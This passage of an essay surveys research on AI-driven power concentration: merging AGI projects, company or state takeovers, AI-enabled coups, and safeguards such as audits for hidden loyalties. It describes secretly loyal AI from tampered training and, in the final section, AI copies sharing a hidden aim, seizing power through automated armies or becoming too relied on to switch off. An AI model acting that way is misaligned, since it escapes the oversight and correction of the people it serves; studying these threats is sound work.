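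Merging projects might also slow the work. *Should there be just one western AGI project* argues that a central project would probably be more bureaucratic, and that having fewer projects could mean fewer new ideas. If the merger gains ten months at the start but the project then works at 80 per cent of the old pace, it loses 2.4 months a year, and the gain is gone after a little over four years. At half the old pace, the gain lasts 20 months. Pooling therefore makes most sense to someone who expects the decisive period to start soon and be short.

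China might respond by pooling its own chips, as the same essay points out. Chinese AI computing power is divided among many companies, so pooling it could help China at least as much as pooling would help the United States. With five times China's computing power, a pooled American project would have an advantage worth about 11 months by the same formula, if it kept its methods secret.

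## Who would hold the power

If the United States merged its AI companies and pulled more than a year ahead, the lead would nominally be the country's, but whoever could tell the AI what to do and change its rules would hold the power. That could be a president, a chief executive, a board representing several governments or, if nobody could control the AI, the AI itself.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes how a project could end up ruling without having planned to. Developers who can make an AI follow instructions still have to decide whom it should obey when its written principles are unclear, and who may rewrite those principles. The obvious choice is the project's own governing board, which would then also control any later systems the AI helped to build. If an intelligence explosion gave those systems a decisive strategic advantage before anyone stepped in, the board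 would in effect be the world's government. Its members could publish the models or hand them to elected leaders, but nobody could force them to.

Forethought thinks this depends on how fast the intelligence explosion is, how long it lasts, and how far it can go without help from outside the project. The last condition currently looks the hardest to meet, because the leading developers rely on chip factories in Taiwan and suppliers in many other countries.

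### A company

No company earns even 1 per cent of world output, as Rose Hadshar points out in *Extreme power concentration*. In an appendix to his growth paper for Forethought, Davidson asks whether a company could still outgrow the rest of the world combined.

The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might automate AI research before its rivals and use its lead to attract investment and buy most of the world's AI chips. Meanwhile, it would lobby the government, fight antitrust cases and try to make officials dependent on its services. It would then control nearly all of the world's high-quality mental labour, but it would still need factories and machines.

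The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. Davidson supposes that the company acquires $1 trillion of its own and then has nine months before a competitor catches up. Its capital would have to double every month:

$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

Davidson himself estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double just after AGI. At that rate the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months, and would need more than eight and a half years to reach $400 trillion. He concluded that a company could plausibly outgrow the world but probably wouldn't. He later raised his estimate because a software intelligence explosion might first give the company AI that could build things much faster.

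His starting assumptions are generous. A trillion dollars is more than Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan to invest in 2026. Nine months is a long time to keep a monopoly when the leading American companies overtake one another every few months.

The company's own government is still the larger obstacle. It has an army and would want to intervene long before the company owned half of the world's industry, because factories on that scale could produce weapons. The company would have to build its own forces without anyone stopping it, or gain control of the government's forces.

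It might manage the second without open conflict. In a fictional scenario by Hadshar, the US government merges all American AI development under a council of nine, and the leading company gets three of the seats. The company also supplies the council's security systems and its AI advisers, whose forecasts and recommendations subtly favour the company. Within a few years its executives are making the important decisions, although they have never had a majority. The scenario shows why counting seats on a board may not reveal who is in charge, though it is not evidence that this would happen.

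Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos in 2026 is a small real example of a company's power over access. The company considered the model too dangerous to release publicly because of its hacking abilities, so it gave access to selected partners, including Apple, Google and JP Morgan Chase, so they could strengthen their defences. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* calls this a sensible precaution but objects that one private company decided, without any agreed criteria, who could protect themselves. The restriction mattered only briefly, because Anthropic launched the almost equally capable Claude Fable 5 about two months later.

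### A small group inside a state

A state with a decisive lead would be more likely than a company to become a singleton, because it would already have armed forces, tax collectors and courts. But it would matter a great deal whether the state's institutions could still restrain its leaders.

In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could remove one of the oldest limits on rulers. Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight and civil servants to carry out policies, and has to keep enough of them loyal because they can refuse, leak plans or change sides. If AI could replace them, a small group or even one person might be able to seize power without their cooperation, including in an established democracy. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the top AI projects are the most likely to try.

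One worry is that AI systems could openly obey one leader instead of the law. Others might be secretly loyal, appearing to serve the public while working for whoever tampered with their training. A few people might also keep the best systems to themselves, leaving nobody else with AI good enough to detect or resist their actions.

Each of these dangers grows as armed forces automate. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that commanders will replace human operators with faster and perhaps cheaper AI, because refusing will look irresponsible. It asks whether such systems would allow the kind of human disobedience that nuclear safety has depended on. It suggests each country should insist that its adversaries keep people in control of their weapons. This is an unusual demand to make of a rival, but it makes sense if the alternative is an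 army that one person can command alone.

An automated army could also fall into foreign hands. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that a cyberattack could disable such an army or even give the attacker control of it.

Taking over one country would not by itself create a singleton. Hadshar stresses that no institution today, not even the most powerful government, makes all the important decisions. A small group could create a singleton most quickly by seizing a state that already had a decisive strategic advantage. If the state was only a few months ahead, the group would face the same nuclear-armed rivals as the government it had overthrown, probably with fewer allies.

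There are also reasons to doubt that a coup at home would succeed. Mature democracies almost never have coups, and powerful people who stood to lose from one would resist it. In poorer or less stable countries, a few battalions have sometimes seized power by persuading the rest of the army to stay out of it. AI would make a coup easier only if it replaced most of the people who could block it. An army that used AI to analyse satellite pictures but kept people in charge of its weapons, fuel and communications would still have many people who could do so.

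### Safeguards against a coup

Most proposed safeguards try to replicate the restraint that soldiers and officials now provide, either in machines or in the rules around them. Developers could train AI to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone seize power. Auditors could search models for hidden loyalties, and better security inside the labs would make these harder to insert. Hadshar also suggests giving Congress and independent auditors access to the best systems, protecting whistleblowers, and building data centres in several democracies.

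The main weakness of these safeguards is that people in authority could remove them when they became inconvenient. Teaching AI to obey the law is particularly difficult in a constitutional crisis, when the two sides disagree about what the law is. If the president and the Supreme Court gave an automated army conflicting orders, its developers would have had to decide in advance whose to follow.

Measures that keep one actor from seizing power can help another do so. Closer government supervision of AI companies would make a takeover harder for an executive but might make it easier for a president. Hadshar warns that publicity could also backfire, by giving ambitious people ideas or starting a scramble among factions to seize power first. She therefore prefers measures that would be hard to abuse, such as transparency and audits, to detailed public accounts of how a coup might work.

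Researchers do not agree on what these safeguards should mainly prevent. Hadshar reports in *New 80k problem profile* that some fear a company's chief executive will seize power, while others fear a head of state will. Some expect economic forces to concentrate power even if nobody sets out to seize it, which audits for secret loyalties would not prevent. For example, if automation meant that a few AI companies paid most of a country's taxes, its government would have less reason to care what voters wanted.

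### One project or several

In deciding whether to merge their AI projects, the United States and its allies would largely be choosing between these dangers and those of competition. *Should there be just one western AGI project* considers both sides and tentatively argues against merging.

The case for one project is much the same as Aschenbrenner's. Without Western competitors, a single project could take more care over safety, and a longer lead over China might let it pause at the most dangerous stage. It would also have fewer security systems to defend and more government help defending them.

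Each of these advantages is smaller than it first appears. Teams inside one project can still race, and regulation could restrain several companies without merging them. Competition sometimes improves safety, because companies examine one another's products and want to look responsible. A merger might also push China to move faster, and a government that had justified the project as a way to beat China might find it politically difficult to pause. Better security would probably work well against criminals and small states, but less well against China, which has the skill and motive to keep trying.

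The case against a single project is that it would weaken checks and balances. No competing experts could spot a hidden loyalty or expose misconduct. The project would have less reason to sell its best systems, which would leave everyone else weaker by comparison. It would also work more closely with the government, since a president can deal personally with one project much more easily than with five, and the project and the government would become less independent of each other.

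The same is true of military supplies. If every automated weapon ran on one project's model, a single act of tampering could compromise the whole arsenal. Buying from several suppliers would make that harder, provided the armed forces let each supplier check the others' work.

Whether merging AI projects would be safer depends on how likely an AI is to escape human control. Suppose a merger would cut that risk by a tenth but raise the risk of dictatorship from 5 to 10 per cent, and that both outcomes are equally bad. The merger would add five percentage points of risk. It would remove one point if the risk of losing control were 10 per cent and six if it were 60 per cent, so it would remove more risk than it added only in the second case. These numbers are invented, but Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, which helps explain why they lean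 against merging. They also say that how well a project is run matters more than how many projects there are.

Some compromises would keep part of the benefit of both a single central project and several competing ones. A central project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then share models almost as good as its best with private companies that would adapt and sell them. Alternatively, several projects could continue, but the leader would have to sell its rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one (counting better algorithms as extra compute). If algorithms become six times as efficient each year and training runs stay the same size, a tenfold gap equals about 15 months of progress. That is longer than any lead an American company has now, so the rule would change little at first. In an intelligence explosion, the same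 gap might represent only weeks, and the rule would then seriously limit the leader.

Hadshar and Davidson also reject the claim that a merger is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of projects, but if the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of building it, the market can support at least two. Governments can get what they need for national security through contracts, as they do with other weapons suppliers.

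### A coalition of democracies

If one project is going to become a world government, Forethought would prefer several democracies to run it together. A president who turned authoritarian would then face partners with some control over the project. Forethought would not include every country, partly because the United States would never give up so much power.

It also argues that most of the benefit comes from moving from one ruler to 100 million represented citizens, which multiplies the number of people with a say by 100 million. Expanding from there to all eight billion people multiplies it by only 80. This is a good argument against dictatorship but a poor one for excluding the other 7.9 billion people, who would still think their exclusion mattered even though the ratio was smaller.

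Forethought would give each member a fixed share of the votes. If votes depended on population, a country could take over by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps by creating digital citizens. If every country had one vote, a member with 3.4 million people would have 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. But fixed shares could become very unfair as populations changed.

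The arrangement would be temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after some years, as the members of the satellite organization Intelsat once did. Forethought expects people to design a better world government after they have had more time to think and AI to help them. The risk is that whoever physically controls the AI when the agreement expires will have little reason to give anything up.

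In a coalition that included the United States, the location of the chips and the command of the armed forces might matter more than the votes. If all the data centres and automated weapons were under American command, the other members would have a say only for as long as Washington allowed it. Hosting some of the data centres and keeping their own armies would give them more protection, but it would also make the coalition slower to act and easier to break up.

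Forethought, like Aschenbrenner, would offer countries outside the coalition a share of the benefits and a promise to leave them alone, so that they have less reason to attack the project. It would give the authoritarian ones little formal power.

### The AI itself

All of this assumes that people would stay in control of the AI. According to Amadori and colleagues, that assumption is the main difference between those who expect one actor to dominate the world with superintelligence and those who expect superintelligence to cause human extinction. Both groups think superintelligence would be powerful enough to defeat everyone else, but they disagree about whether its owners could control it.

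A leading AI project might run millions of copies of one model, and it is not obvious whether they would amount to one agent. The copies would have the same trained parameters but different instructions and information. In everyday use, they can work against each other if their users have opposing goals. For example, two companies suing each other could use the same model, and each copy would try to win for its own client.

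But the copies would share whatever their training had put into them, including a hidden loyalty or an aim that nobody intended. Suppose a plot requires 1,000 people to keep a secret, and each has a 99 per cent chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them stay silent is

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004

or about 1 in 23,000. If 1,000 copies of a model all make the same choice, the chance is 99 per cent. Real people influence one another, and real copies do not always behave identically, so the contrast would be less extreme. It also works in both directions, because a model that reliably refused to join a plot would refuse in every copy.

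If the copies would pursue a common aim when their instructions conflicted, they could form the single decision-making agency in Bostrom's definition of a singleton, even if they did different jobs and never shared their thoughts. Otherwise, control would stay with the people giving the instructions.

An AI with aims of its own would still need a way to act on them. An automated army would give it one immediately. It might also gain power more slowly, as governments and companies came to depend on it too heavily to turn it off. If several developers had built powerful systems with different aims, no single system would automatically rule. One would have to defeat the rest, or they would have to agree to act together.

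Someone who used AI to seize power might make it more likely that the AI itself ends up holding it. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that the plotters would have to trust the AI with the takeover and could not easily use other people to keep it under control. They would be removing the soldiers and officials who might have stopped them and who might also have stopped the AI. If the AI then handed over power, that would be some evidence that it shared their aims, but they would find out only after losing the means to resist it. Hadshar thinks fear of this might deter some would-be dictators.
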